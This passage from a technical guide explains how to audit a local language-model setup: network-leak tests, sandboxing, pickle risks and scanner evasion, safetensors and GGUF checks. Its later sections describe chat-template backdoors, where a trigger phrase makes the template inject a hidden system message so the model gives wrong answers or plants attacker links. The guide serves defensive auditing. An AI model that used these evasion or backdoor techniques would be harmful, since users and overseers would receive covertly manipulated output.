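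Without decryption, the auditor can still compare sizes. A page of plain English text has about 3,000 characters, at roughly one byte each, so for a 50-page document:

50 × 3,000 bytes = 150,000 bytes, or about 150 kB.

An update check normally sends a few kilobytes, so uploading a whole document stands out, even if the program compresses it to a third of its size. The auditor should count only the bytes sent, and start after the model download has finished, because a laptop receiving a 4 GB file can send tens of megabytes of acknowledgements, which would hide the upload.

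Comparing two chats makes the test more sensitive. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) measured programs that passed queries to remote models. For each of 1,000 queries per model, it recorded the bytes that moved between programs on the same machine and the bytes exchanged with the remote server. An auditor can take the same two measurements while asking about a one-page document and then a 50-page one. Local traffic should grow with the document. If the bytes sent over Wi-Fi also grow, the text is probably leaving the laptop.

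This test misses small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long, less than the ordinary variation in size between two web requests, and the agreed price in a contract is even shorter. A program could also send the document slowly. If it sent 1,000 bytes with each hourly update check, 150 kB would take 150 hours, or just over six days.

### Silence: 300 sessions without a connection

Trinh, in *How to verify your AI tool makes zero network calls (Wireshark guide)*, calls a Wireshark capture the "definitive" way to verify that a tool is offline. Trinh sells an offline document tool, and the guide reports no measurements. Even many clean captures do not prove that a tool is offline.

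Suppose the auditor records 300 sessions and finds no unexplained connection. If each session independently has the same probability *p* of producing one, the probability of 300 silent sessions is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/300 = 0.01, or 1% per session.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The bound is useful, but someone who has 500 sessions a year could still have about five unexplained connections. It also holds only if the auditor would have noticed every connection. If the method caught only one in three, the bound would be about 3%.

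The larger assumption is that the 300 sessions were representative. A runner could contain hidden code that sends a document only if the document names a certain company. If no test document named that company, all 300 sessions would be silent, just as they would be with a clean runner. The result therefore gives no reason to favor either explanation, and 3,000 more sessions of the same kind wouldn't help. The auditor can try different dates, languages and document types, but can't try every condition an attacker might have chosen.

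### Blocking the connection

A working block stops the contracts from leaving over the network whether or not the trigger occurs. Since the most important question here is whether they can leave that way, blocking gives better evidence than watching. It doesn't show that the runner is honest, but it lets an auditor test the barrier instead of everything the runner might do. The barrier is much easier to test because the auditor can attempt a forbidden connection at any time, but can't produce an unknown trigger on demand.

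An application's offline setting is not a substitute for blocking its network traffic. Open WebUI's offline mode stops version checks and some downloads, but according to its guide, the settings "do not block outbound connections". The guide adds that a successful chat without internet access doesn't prove the application is isolated.

| Method | What it stops | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
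| Firewall rule for the runner | the runner's own connections | connections by other programs, often DNS lookups through the system |
| Restricted user account | reading files that the account has no permission to open | all network traffic, unless a firewall rule covers the account |
| Container on an internal network | direct connections to the internet | connections to services on the laptop, DNS in some older Docker versions |
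| Container with no network | all ordinary network traffic, including DNS | shared folders and sockets, attacks on the shared operating-system kernel |
| Virtual machine with no network adapter | the same, with a separate kernel | shared folders, the shared clipboard, flaws in the virtual-machine software |
| Disconnected computer | all network traffic while it stays disconnected | USB drives, and stored data after someone reconnects it |

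A firewall rule is the quickest of these to set up. On Linux, it can cover everything that runs under Ollama's account while leaving the local address open for the chat window:

```shell
sudo iptables -I OUTPUT ! -o lo -m owner --uid-owner ollama -j REJECT
sudo ip6tables -I OUTPUT ! -o lo -m owner --uid-owner ollama -j REJECT
```

The rules disappear at the next restart unless the user saves them. They also fail to block DNS queries on many Linux systems, where a local service forwards programs' queries under a different account. A hostile program could put data into the names it looks up, and the server responsible for those names would receive it. Willison's note on *httpjail*, an experimental tool that filters a single program's web traffic, describes a similar gap, since the tool permits all DNS queries by default. The chat application needs its own rule because it reads the documents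 and usually runs under the user's account.

Docker containers have had the same weakness. Docker offers "internal" networks without internet access, but Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-29018* describes how some versions on Linux forwarded DNS queries from these networks to outside servers, so a compromised container could have sent data out. Docker's developers fixed this in versions 23.0.11, 25.0.4 and 26.0.0, and Docker Desktop was not affected. Containers on an internal network can also still reach services on the host, as Learn Docker's *Docker network and network namespaces in practice* explains. If one of those services is a proxy with internet access, the container can reach the internet through it.

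The option `--network=none` is stricter and leaves the container with no DNS and no route to any other machine. Open WebUI's *air gapped* uses it in an example for a machine without internet access, where the user downloads the container image and the model beforehand and carries them over. The remaining openings are those the user makes, such as a shared folder that a backup service uploads. ezra-hulsman.workers.dev's *Claude Sandbox*, a personal project, deliberately uses a shared folder this way. Its sandbox has no network, but a socket in the folder connects it to a proxy outside.

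Isolating a runner can slow it down. Ollama warns that Docker Desktop on a Mac cannot use the graphics processor, so a model that runs at a comfortable speed outside a container may be slow inside one. Disconnecting the whole Mac for the session keeps the full speed, but a hostile runner could save the session's text and send it when the Wi-Fi returns. Quitting the runner before reconnecting does not prevent this if it has left a process running in the background. A spare computer that never goes back online avoids the problem, as does a virtual machine that the user deletes before reconnecting.

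The person should test whichever barrier they choose before opening the first contract. From inside the same container, virtual machine or account, they try to open a known website, look up a domain name that the system has not looked up before, and connect to another device on the home network. All three attempts should fail. The capture should keep running outside the barrier, where any packets from these tests would reveal a leak. If the firewall can log refused connections, the person should also read that log, because an attempt to reach an unknown server while the runner summarises a contract is a reason to stop using the runner.

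## Checking weight files for executable code: pickle, scanners and safetensors

A sandbox without a network stops code in a malicious file from sending the contracts away, but the code can still read or destroy everything inside the sandbox, so it is better to find it before loading the file. The chat model is unlikely to be a pickle, because llama.cpp loads only GGUF files. But searching a folder of contracts usually requires a second, smaller model, an embedding model, which turns passages of text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. Transcribing a recorded meeting requires a third model. These additional models often run in Python, and some still come as pickles.

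### How a pickle runs code

A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, count 68 kinds of instruction. They work on a stack, a pile of values from which Python takes the newest first. Rebuilding a tensor goes roughly like this:

1. An instruction gives the name of a function and of the library that contains it. Python imports the library and puts the function on the stack.
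2. Further instructions put the function's arguments on the stack. For a tensor, these include its dimensions and the place where its numbers begin.
3. A call instruction makes Python take the function and its arguments off the stack, call the function and put the result back.
4. Other instructions may change the new object, for example by setting its attributes.
5. A stop instruction ends the process, and the program receives the object on top of the stack.

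The format does not limit the choice of function in step 1. A legitimate file uses a function that rebuilds tensors, but a malicious file can use one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. Python then runs the command while loading the file. The file may still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickles on Hugging Face that stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's machine.

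A patch can't remove pickle's ability to run code when loading a file. Python's developers designed pickle to save almost any object, and the author of a class can choose which function rebuilds it.

Pickles have many file endings, including `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.pth`, `.ckpt`, `.joblib` and the uninformative `.bin`. A current PyTorch file is a ZIP archive with a pickle inside, next to the raw numbers. An auditor can extract that pickle and print its instructions without running them:

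```shell
unzip model.pt '*/data.pkl'
python3 -m pickletools */data.pkl
```

The lines with `GLOBAL` or `STACK_GLOBAL` matter most, because these instructions import functions. Names from `torch` are normal there, while `os`, `subprocess` or `eval` needs an explanation. Reading everything by hand is rarely practical. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the loading of about a thousand files and recorded 2,995 steps per file on average.

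### How common pickles still are

Published counts of pickle files differ widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Kellas and colleagues looked at the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (the pages where publishers keep a model's files) with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. They found that 44.9% contained a pickle, and many of these also had a safetensors version. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, compared with over 400 million for those with only pickles.

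Qin and colleagues found a much lower share, 9.3%. They examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. Of these, 929 contained pickle files, with 9,544 files in total, or about ten each. The paper's summary says that these repositories "rely on Pickle", but the count shows only that each contains at least one pickle file.

The two counts together suggest that popular new models use pickle much less often than old ones, but they don't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year. The older count includes repositories of any age, and people still download models from 2021. It also identified pickles by file ending, which can mislead. When Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 suspected pickles for which Hugging Face had no scan result, they found that 580 did not need pickle.

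Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face over two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files, but they don't explain how they counted. Upload totals are also a poor measure of what people download, since they include abandoned experiments.

The person with the contracts can therefore expect a popular new model to contain no pickle files, but should check older embedding and speech models file by file.

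### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch, the Python library most developers use to train models, has a restricted mode for loading pickles, set with `weights_only=True`. In this mode, PyTorch checks each function or class the pickle imports against a short list of those needed to rebuild tensors, and stops with an error if it finds anything else. The mode was added in version 1.13 and became the default in 2.6.

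The restricted mode also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues compared the pickles in 1,426 popular repositories with the list and found that 219 repositories (15%) had at least one file that the mode would reject. Library developers then get complaints from users, and some turn the mode off. The language library flair does this in its own loading function, so PyTorch's default doesn't protect people who load models through flair. However, all 76 embedding models that Kellas and colleagues tested from the widely used sentence_transformers library loaded in the restricted mode.

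OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch that let a model file run code even with `weights_only=True`, and rates it critical, with a score of 9.3. The person who reported the flaw points out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had treated this mode as safe, so people who had followed the advice were exposed. The flaw affects version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

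A second flaw followed in January 2026. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a crafted file loaded in the restricted mode could corrupt memory and possibly run code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates it at 8.8, and PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes it. Anyone who has to load a pickle should first check the installed version with `python3 -c "import torch; print(torch.__version__)"`. This command doesn't show the version of any separate copy of PyTorch that an application may include.

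PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, replaces PyTorch's single list of allowed classes and functions with a separate list for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to identify those a model from that library could need. When a file refers to anything else, PickleBall inserts a dummy object and raises an error only if the dummy is used. Building a list took a median of 14 seconds.

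Kellas and colleagues tested PyTorch's restricted mode and PickleBall on 252 benign files and 84 malicious ones. Most of the malicious files had been found earlier on Hugging Face, and the researchers made two themselves. Both loaders blocked all 84. PyTorch's restricted mode loaded 157 of the benign files, and PickleBall loaded 201. The gain came from four libraries whose models PyTorch's mode had rejected entirely. PickleBall still loaded only 19 of 63 files from the two versions of YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models.

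### How scanners decide

A scanner examines a file without loading it. It finds the pickle, reads through its instructions and notes which functions they import. Scanners differ mainly in how they classify the file based on those imports.

- ModelScan, from Protect AI, has a list of forbidden functions. It passes anything that isn't on the list.
- Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, decompiles the pickle, which means that it writes out Python code that would do the same thing. A person can read this code. For its automatic verdict, Fickling uses a short list of allowed functions and flags the rest.
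- PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, uses both kinds of list. For functions on neither list, it leaves the decision to the user.
- SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, is a learned classifier. It works out what share of a file's instructions belongs to each of the 68 kinds, and a model trained on labelled examples decides whether the mixture looks malicious. It doesn't use the names of the imported functions.
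- DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, simulates the loading and puts a placeholder wherever Python would import or call a risky function. It then cuts the record down to the steps connected with those functions and has a language model judge whether they serve to rebuild a model.

DITTO addresses a weakness of lists. The function `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, is useful to attackers, but legitimate YOLO models also need it. A list can only allow or forbid the name, but a scanner can distinguish the two uses by checking what the file does with `getattr`.

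ModelTracer instead loads the file in isolation and raises an alarm if doing so starts a program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. It caught only 44 of the 84 malicious files in Kellas and colleagues' test, partly because it does not treat reading or writing files as suspicious. This approach also requires a sandbox that malicious code cannot escape.

### What the tests found

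In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested scanners against three new kinds of attack. They inserted each kind into 1,000 popular benign models, which gave 3,000 malicious files. The malicious code was in a separately published Python package, in a file shipped beside the model, or in a replacement for a Python module that scanners trust. They also tested the scanners on 3,000 benign files. Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 benign files, including many from Kellas and colleagues' collection.

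| Test | Tool | Malicious files caught | Benign files flagged or blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kellas and colleagues | ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| | PyTorch's restricted mode | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| | PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 |
| Ohayon and colleagues | SafePickle, own files | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| | SafePickle, PickleBall's files | 93.0% | 39.2% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | PickleScan | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
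| | ModelScan | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| | Fickling | 3,000 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 |
| | PyTorch's restricted mode | 2,039 of 3,000 | 54 of 3,000 |
| Qin and colleagues | ModelScan | 91.6% | 4.9% |
| | PickleScan | 100% | 28.7% |
| | Fickling | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| | DITTO | 100% | 0.7% |

In this test, PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the attacks designed to get past them, but both caught 84 of 85 malicious files from an earlier collection of real attacks. They are good at recognising attacks that their developers have seen. Fickling's perfect score means little, since it also flagged 94% of the benign files.

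PyTorch's restricted mode stopped all the attacks that used a package or an accompanying file, but only 39 of the 1,000 that replaced a trusted module. In those 1,000, the pickle contains a permitted name that leads to the attacker's code. The attacker must get the altered module into the user's Python environment along with the model. Pradhan and colleagues patched the restricted mode to check the environment for tampering, which improved its results.

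Qin and colleagues' percentages cover only the files that each tool managed to scan, so they overstate how well the older scanners perform. ModelScan marked seven malicious files as safe. If these make up 8.4% of the malicious files it scanned, it scanned about 83 of the 92 and detected about 76, or 83% of the total. PickleScan's 100% also leaves out at least seven malicious files that it couldn't scan. Anyone who uses these tools should treat a failed scan as a warning that the file may be malicious.

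SafePickle's rates come from a small test. Ohayon and colleagues collected 727 files, 79 of them malicious, and set some aside for testing. A fifth of the collection would contain about 16 malicious files, and a detection rate of 87.5% fits catching 14 of them. With so few files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. The classifier also flagged 39% of the benign files from Kellas and colleagues, so it had partly learned what was typical of its own collection. It caught all nine hard-to-scan files that Ohayon's team built, but that is weaker evidence of its accuracy because it flags so many unfamiliar files.

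DITTO has the best figures, but they come from its developers' own test and depend on which language model judges the files. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Three runs with the default model produced 20 false alarms, and in seven of these the model described the file as harmless and then called it malicious. Attackers might also hide instructions to the judging model in the file. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, and it did not work.

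The studies also contradict one another. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every benign file in PickleBall's collection, while Kellas and colleagues report that it flagged 16 of 252 for almost the same files. At least one team must have misread the tool's output or run it differently, and the low figure is more credible because Qin and colleagues also found a low one. PickleScan flagged none of the benign files in one test and 28.7% in Qin and colleagues' test, probably because they count a warning about an unknown function as an alarm. It's worth checking what the researchers counted as an alarm before relying on any of these rates.

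### Why scanners miss files

A scanner can miss a malicious pickle if it doesn't find the pickle, stops reading before the end, doesn't classify the function the pickle calls as dangerous, or matches the function's name to the wrong code.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, studied the first three. They found 22 ways in which five common Python libraries can reach a pickle inside a file, for example through an archive or a compressed archive within another archive. They tested four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan and two services running on Hugging Face, one from its own team and one from Protect AI. All four completely missed 19 of the 22. The scanners look for pickles with their own code, and if this code handles fewer kinds of packaging than the library does, the library can load pickles that the scanner has not checked.

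Some scanners also stop when they meet something unexpected, even though Python would carry on. Liu and colleagues found nine such cases, seven of which got past all four scanners. In Python's own library and three common packages, they also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, often because a harmless-looking function passes its input to a dangerous one. The best scanner missed 89% of these functions. The researchers deliberately looked for gaps, so these figures don't measure how many real malicious files escape detection.

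The developers have since closed some of the gaps. But when Qin and colleagues rebuilt seven of the packaging examples in 2026 and tried them on the latest versions of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, none of the three tools could scan any of the seven. Other gaps are harder to fix because legitimate users depend on the behaviour. NVIDIA put off fixing one route in its NeMo library for a year, saying that a fix would make the application unusable.

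The fourth failure is the hardest to fix by adding names to the list, because the same name can lead to different code depending on what is installed on the machine or what earlier instructions in the same pickle have changed. The replaced modules described by Pradhan and colleagues exploit the first possibility. Qin and colleagues found two attacks that exploit the second, and ModelScan missed both. A pickle can also load a second file that contains the malicious code, so the scanned file may contain nothing worse than an instruction to open that file.

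### What an alarm means

Most alarms are false even if the scanner is good, because malicious files are rare. Suppose a site holds 1,000,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of malicious files and flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 95 malicious files and 9,999 harmless ones.

Malicious files flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Harmless files flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of alarms that are true: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.94%

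Fewer than one alarm in 100 is true if 100 files per million are malicious, which is a realistic assumption. Pradhan and colleagues mention an earlier search, MalHug, that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, or 120 per million, not counting any it missed. Even with a better scanner, most alarms would be false. At the rates reported for DITTO, 100% detection and 0.7% false alarms, a million files would produce 100 true alarms and 6,999 false ones, so 1.4% of the alarms would be true. For half of its alarms to be true, a scanner with 95% detection could flag only about one harmless file in 10,500.

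Hugging Face's own labels show the same effect. Qin and colleagues collected pickles from popular repositories, and Hugging Face had marked 21 of them "unsafe". They inspected all 21 and found them benign. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. Another 2,998 files had the milder label "caution", which is too common to help anyone choose between files. Liu and colleagues expect users to stop reading such warnings.

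An alarm is more likely to be true if the file was already suspicious. If one in 100 files posted by unknown uploaders under borrowed model names were malicious, the same scanner would flag 95 malicious and 99 harmless files out of 10,000, so about half of the alarms would be true. In either case, if the same model is available as safetensors or GGUF, the person with the contracts can delete the pickle and use that version without finding out whether the alarm was true.

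In the example, 989,906 files pass the scan and five of them are malicious, so a clean result lowers the risk from one in 10,000 to about one in 198,000. This assumes that the scanner catches 95% of the attacks in circulation. But PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are free, so an attacker can test a file with them and adjust it until it passes, then upload it. For files adjusted this way, a clean result does not lower the risk.

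### The safetensors layout

Safetensors avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. A file has three parts.

| Part | Length | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Header length | 8 bytes | a number, N |
| Header | N bytes | text in JSON, a common format for structured data |
| Data | the rest of the file | the numbers of all tensors, one tensor after another |

For each tensor, the header gives a name, a number type, the dimensions, and the positions in the data where the tensor starts and ends. It may also contain some free text about the model. A file with a single tensor of 10 by 100 numbers, at 32 bits each, could have this header:

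```json
{"embeddings": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [10, 100], "data_offsets": [0, 4000]}}
```

The loader can check these values against each other. The tensor has 10 × 100 = 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes each, so it must occupy 4,000 bytes, which is the difference between the two positions. Any next tensor must start at position 4,000. After these checks, the loader copies the bytes into memory. The header has no field for a function, so a file can run foreign code only by exploiting a bug in the loader.

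A short Python script can read the header without loading the model and compare it with the size of the file:

```python
import json, os, sys

path = sys.argv[1]
with open(path, "rb") as f:
    n = int.from_bytes(f.read(8), "little")
    header = json.loads(f.read(n))
header.pop("__metadata__", None)
end = max(t["data_offsets"][1] for t in header.values())
print(len(header), "tensors")
print("unexplained bytes:", os.path.getsize(path) - 8 - n - end)
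```

The last line should print 0. A positive number means the file has extra data after the last tensor, and a negative number means some of the data is missing. If the script stops with an error at the JSON step, the file is probably not in safetensors format, even if its name ends in .safetensors.

### The Trail of Bits review

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an outside review before making safetensors their default format. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Two consultants from Trail of Bits did the review from 20 to 24 March 2023, with a budget of two person-weeks. They examined one version of the safetensors library and the code that connects it to Python. The library is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. The consultants ran automated tools that search for risky code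 and outdated components, read the code by hand, measured how much of it the existing tests covered, and wrote new tests to check that saving and loading a tensor leaves its data unchanged.

The auditors reported ten findings, none of high severity. Three were medium, three low, three informational, and one of undetermined severity. They rated the library's memory safety as strong, but its arithmetic and its handling of input data as weak. In one medium finding, for example, a file could give dimensions whose product was too large for the computer's number type, so it overflowed and came out wrong. Because of Rust's checks, this would only cause a crash.

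The consultants also found that a safetensors file could be a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. The library checked that the tensors followed one another without gaps, but not that the last one ended where the file did. Someone could therefore append a second model file, and an auditor might examine a harmless model while the runner loaded a different one. To demonstrate this, the consultants published their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four example polyglots.

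A related finding is that parsers handle duplicate tensor names in the header differently. The official library rejects the file, Python's standard JSON reader keeps the second entry, and a popular Go reader keeps the first. The format's documentation didn't specify which behavior was correct.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the developers fixed the missing check that had allowed polyglots, corrected the unclear parts of the specification, and added tests. It also says that the review found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. This is true of the library itself, but the finding of undetermined severity was about a script that came with the library and converted PyTorch files to safetensors. The script loaded the pickle without the restricted mode, so a malicious file could run code on the machine doing the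 conversion.

The review is good evidence that the format's design is sound, and the fixes addressed the clearest flaws in the code. But it covers only one version of one library, from March 2023. A runner may read safetensors files with its own code, which the consultants did not review.

### What a safe format leaves open

The conversion script became a larger problem because Hugging Face offered it as a public service. Anyone could name a public repository, and the service would load its pickle, convert it, and propose the new file to the owner from an official account, SFconvertbot. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes submitting a malicious PyTorch file to the service. The file's code ran inside the service, which had access to the internet and to the official account's access token. With that token, an attacker could have proposed altered models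 to any repository on the site, apparently on Hugging Face's behalf. In a copy of the set-up, HiddenLayer also showed that an attacker could stay in the service and change every model other people converted.

HiddenLayer did not take the token, but raised the possibility that someone else had already compromised the service. Owners tended to trust the official account, which had made 42,657 contributions by then. Google had accepted the account's change to a model with 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, although the researchers saw no sign of tampering in that model. A file from such an attack would be valid safetensors and would run no code, but its weights could differ from the originals. The format protects the laptop while the file loads, but it does not show who made the weights or whether they contain a trained-in trigger.

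A repository usually holds more than the weight file. It may include Python code from the publisher, which `trust_remote_code` allows to run and which is as risky as a pickle even if the weights are in safetensors. Some repositories also list Python packages for the user to install. Pradhan and colleagues showed that malicious code can come from such a package or from a file beside the model, and they recommend that sites scan these lists too. Configuration files should also be checked, because some libraries use them to find other files to load, and one of those can be a pickle.

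Pickles also turn up next to safetensors files. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had adjusted the model and uploaded a pickle with their training settings, which isn't needed to run the model. The person with the contracts should download only the weight file and the configuration files that the runner asks for, and skip any file ending in `.bin`, `.pt`, `.pkl` or `.py`.

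If a model is available only as a pickle, the safest course is to convert it to safetensors in a virtual machine without a network adapter, using an up-to-date PyTorch in its restricted mode. The user then copies only the safetensors file to the laptop and deletes the virtual machine. If the restricted mode fails and hostile code runs during the conversion, it could still change the weights or write a malformed file that exploits a memory error in the runner's loader. Code running in the virtual machine could not open the personnel files, because they were never stored there.

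## Inspecting GGUF files: chat templates and hidden bytes

The chat model is probably in GGUF format. GGUF has no instruction for calling a function, so a GGUF file can't run code the way a pickle can, but a malformed one may exploit an error in the loader. Attackers also rewrite the chat template so that the model receives instructions the user never sees, or attach a program to the end of the file, which runners don't read. An auditor can check for both without loading the model.

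### From the first byte to the last

The llama.cpp project introduced GGUF in August 2023, according to PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats. The specification, which Debian keeps in its source archive, gives this layout:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Header (24 bytes) | the letters GGUF, the format version, the number of tensors, the number of metadata entries |
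| Metadata | named values, such as the architecture, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template |
| Tensor table | each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and starting position |
| Padding | zeros up to the next multiple of 32 bytes, unless the metadata sets another value |
| Data section | the weights of all tensors, with padding between them |

The metadata often takes up several megabytes because it includes the vocabulary, which can have more than 100,000 entries. It may also list the model's author, the person who quantized it and the original repository. Whoever makes the file fills in these fields, so they can help an auditor find the supposed original but don't prove who made the copy.

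### Where the file should end

The tensor table contains everything an auditor needs to work out how long the file should be. A tensor's length follows from its dimensions and number type. For example, the 4-bit format Q4_0 packs 32 weights into 18 bytes, so a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes up:

4,096 × 4,096 ÷ 32 × 18 = 9,437,184 bytes

The starting positions count from the beginning of the data section, not from the beginning of the file. Suppose the data section starts at byte 6,000,000. The last tensor begins 4,800,000,000 bytes into it and is 100,000,000 bytes long. The file should then end at:

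6,000,000 + 4,800,000,000 + 100,000,000 = 4,906,000,000

If the file is 4,907,500,000 bytes long, the auditor has 1.5 MB to explain. Padding after the last tensor accounts for at most 31 bytes. A complete program can fit into 1.5 MB, but that is only 0.03% of the file, so nobody would notice it from the size on a download page.

The llama.cpp project publishes a Python package for reading GGUF files, which users can install with `pip install gguf`. This script uses it to do the calculation and print the chat template:

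```python
import os, sys
from gguf import GGUFReader

path = sys.argv[1]
reader = GGUFReader(path)
end = max(int(t.data_offset) + int(t.n_bytes) for t in reader.tensors)
print("unexplained bytes:", os.path.getsize(path) - end)
for key, field in reader.fields.items():
    if key.startswith("tokenizer.chat_template"):
        print("---", key)
        print(field.contents())
```

A result from 0 to 31 is normal with the default padding. Large models often come in several numbered files, and the auditor has to check each one.

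Runners don't make this check themselves. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the byte ranges that the header points to. The model loads and answers as usual, and the user gets no warning.

The safetensors library has refused files with holes in the data section since its developers added the missing check that Dahlgren and colleagues found. Its documentation on Docs.rs now requires the tensors to cover the whole section. A GGUF loader could apply a similar rule, since the file already contains the numbers needed for the check.

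A correct length doesn't rule out data hidden elsewhere. Düzgün reproduced two other hiding places in the lab, and code hidden in the low bits of the weights wouldn't change the length.

### The chat template as a program

GGUF files usually store the chat template in the metadata under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`. Its language is Jinja2, which has loops, conditions and variables. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* puts the template of Google's Gemma 4 at about 250 lines. A very simple one could look like this:

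```jinja
{%- for message in messages %}
[{{ message.role }}] {{ message.content }}
{%- endfor %}
[assistant]
```

The loop writes each message in the conversation after its sender's role. The last line marks where the model's answer begins. Real templates use the markers from the model's training, and many have extra sections for tools, images or reasoning. Some files contain more than one template, for example a separate one for tool use.

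The runner applies the template before every answer, but the user normally sees only the messages, not the text the template produces from them. Safetensors models also have templates, usually in a separate file such as `chat_template.jinja`, so switching to safetensors avoids the appended program but not a poisoned template.

### Templates that reach the operating system

A template can be dangerous if the program that runs it gives it too much access. In 2024, Patrick Peng found such a flaw (CVE-2024-34359) in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The package ran templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could use the harmless objects it was given to reach Python functions that run commands, and execute code on the user's machine when the model loaded.

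The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.2.72 by running templates in a restricted environment. JFrog, a software security company, says this is the only publicly known case where loading a GGUF model leads to code execution through its template, and that Ollama is not affected. Düzgün adds that runners written in C++ use a restricted template engine that does not use Python.

Attackers still try the method. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes attacks on a honeypot, a decoy server that imitated an exposed Ollama installation. One request tried to create a model with a template that would execute Python code. According to JFrog, this shouldn't work in Ollama.

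For the person with the contracts, this danger is easy to rule out. If an application uses llama-cpp-python, they can check the installed version:

```shell
python3 -c "import llama_cpp; print(llama_cpp.__version__)"
```

### Instructions the user never sees

A template can also do harm without escaping its sandbox, by inserting an attacker's sentence into the text that the model reads. No sandbox prevents this, because templates are meant to add text.

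In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Fogel (2025) demonstrated the attack for Pillar Security on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, by altering the chat template without changing the weights. The template added an instruction only when the user asked for HTML, and the model then put a malicious script into the pages it wrote. It answered general questions and requests for jokes normally.

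Fogel also found that Hugging Face displays only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository. Publishers usually put several quantized versions in one repository, so an attacker can put a clean template in the first file and a poisoned one in the popular 4-bit version. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for choosing trusted models. At the time, LM Studio's search window didn't show templates, so users had little to base that choice on.

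One model was enough to show that the attack exists, but not how widely it works. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, therefore tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They define the poisoned template T′ in terms of the original template T, the conversation *m* and the attacker's text *p*:

- T′(*m*) = *p* followed by T(*m*), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase
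- T′(*m*) = T(*m*), otherwise

Without the trigger phrase, the model receives exactly the same text as with the original template, so chatting with it exposes the difference only if someone happens to use the phrase. When the phrase appears, the template puts the attacker's text first, as a system message, which models learn to treat as having more authority than the user's words.

In the main experiment, each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the poisoned template, and with or without the phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. In a second experiment, it told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker as visible text, in an HTML comment that a browser wouldn't display, or in encoded form.

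| Measurement | No active backdoor | Poisoned template with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct factual answers, average | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Attacker's address, visible | 0% | about 90% |
| Attacker's address, in a comment | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's address, encoded | 0% | 67% |
| Agent carries out the attacker's task, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% at most | 68.9% |
| Same, Mistral-8B | 0.8% at most | 60.9% |
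| Same, Qwen3-8B | 0.8% at most | 19.2% |

The wrong answers were hard to spot. In one example, the output of a model with the active backdoor was that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, which would fit on the laptop, fell from 96.0% to 7.2%. Qwen3-4B was the least affected model, with 67.6% of its answers still correct.

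These figures measure how well models follow instructions, and models unsurprisingly give wrong answers when the system message contains instructions to do so. This matters for an audit because anyone who can upload a file can write that message, and the user has no reason to suspect it exists.

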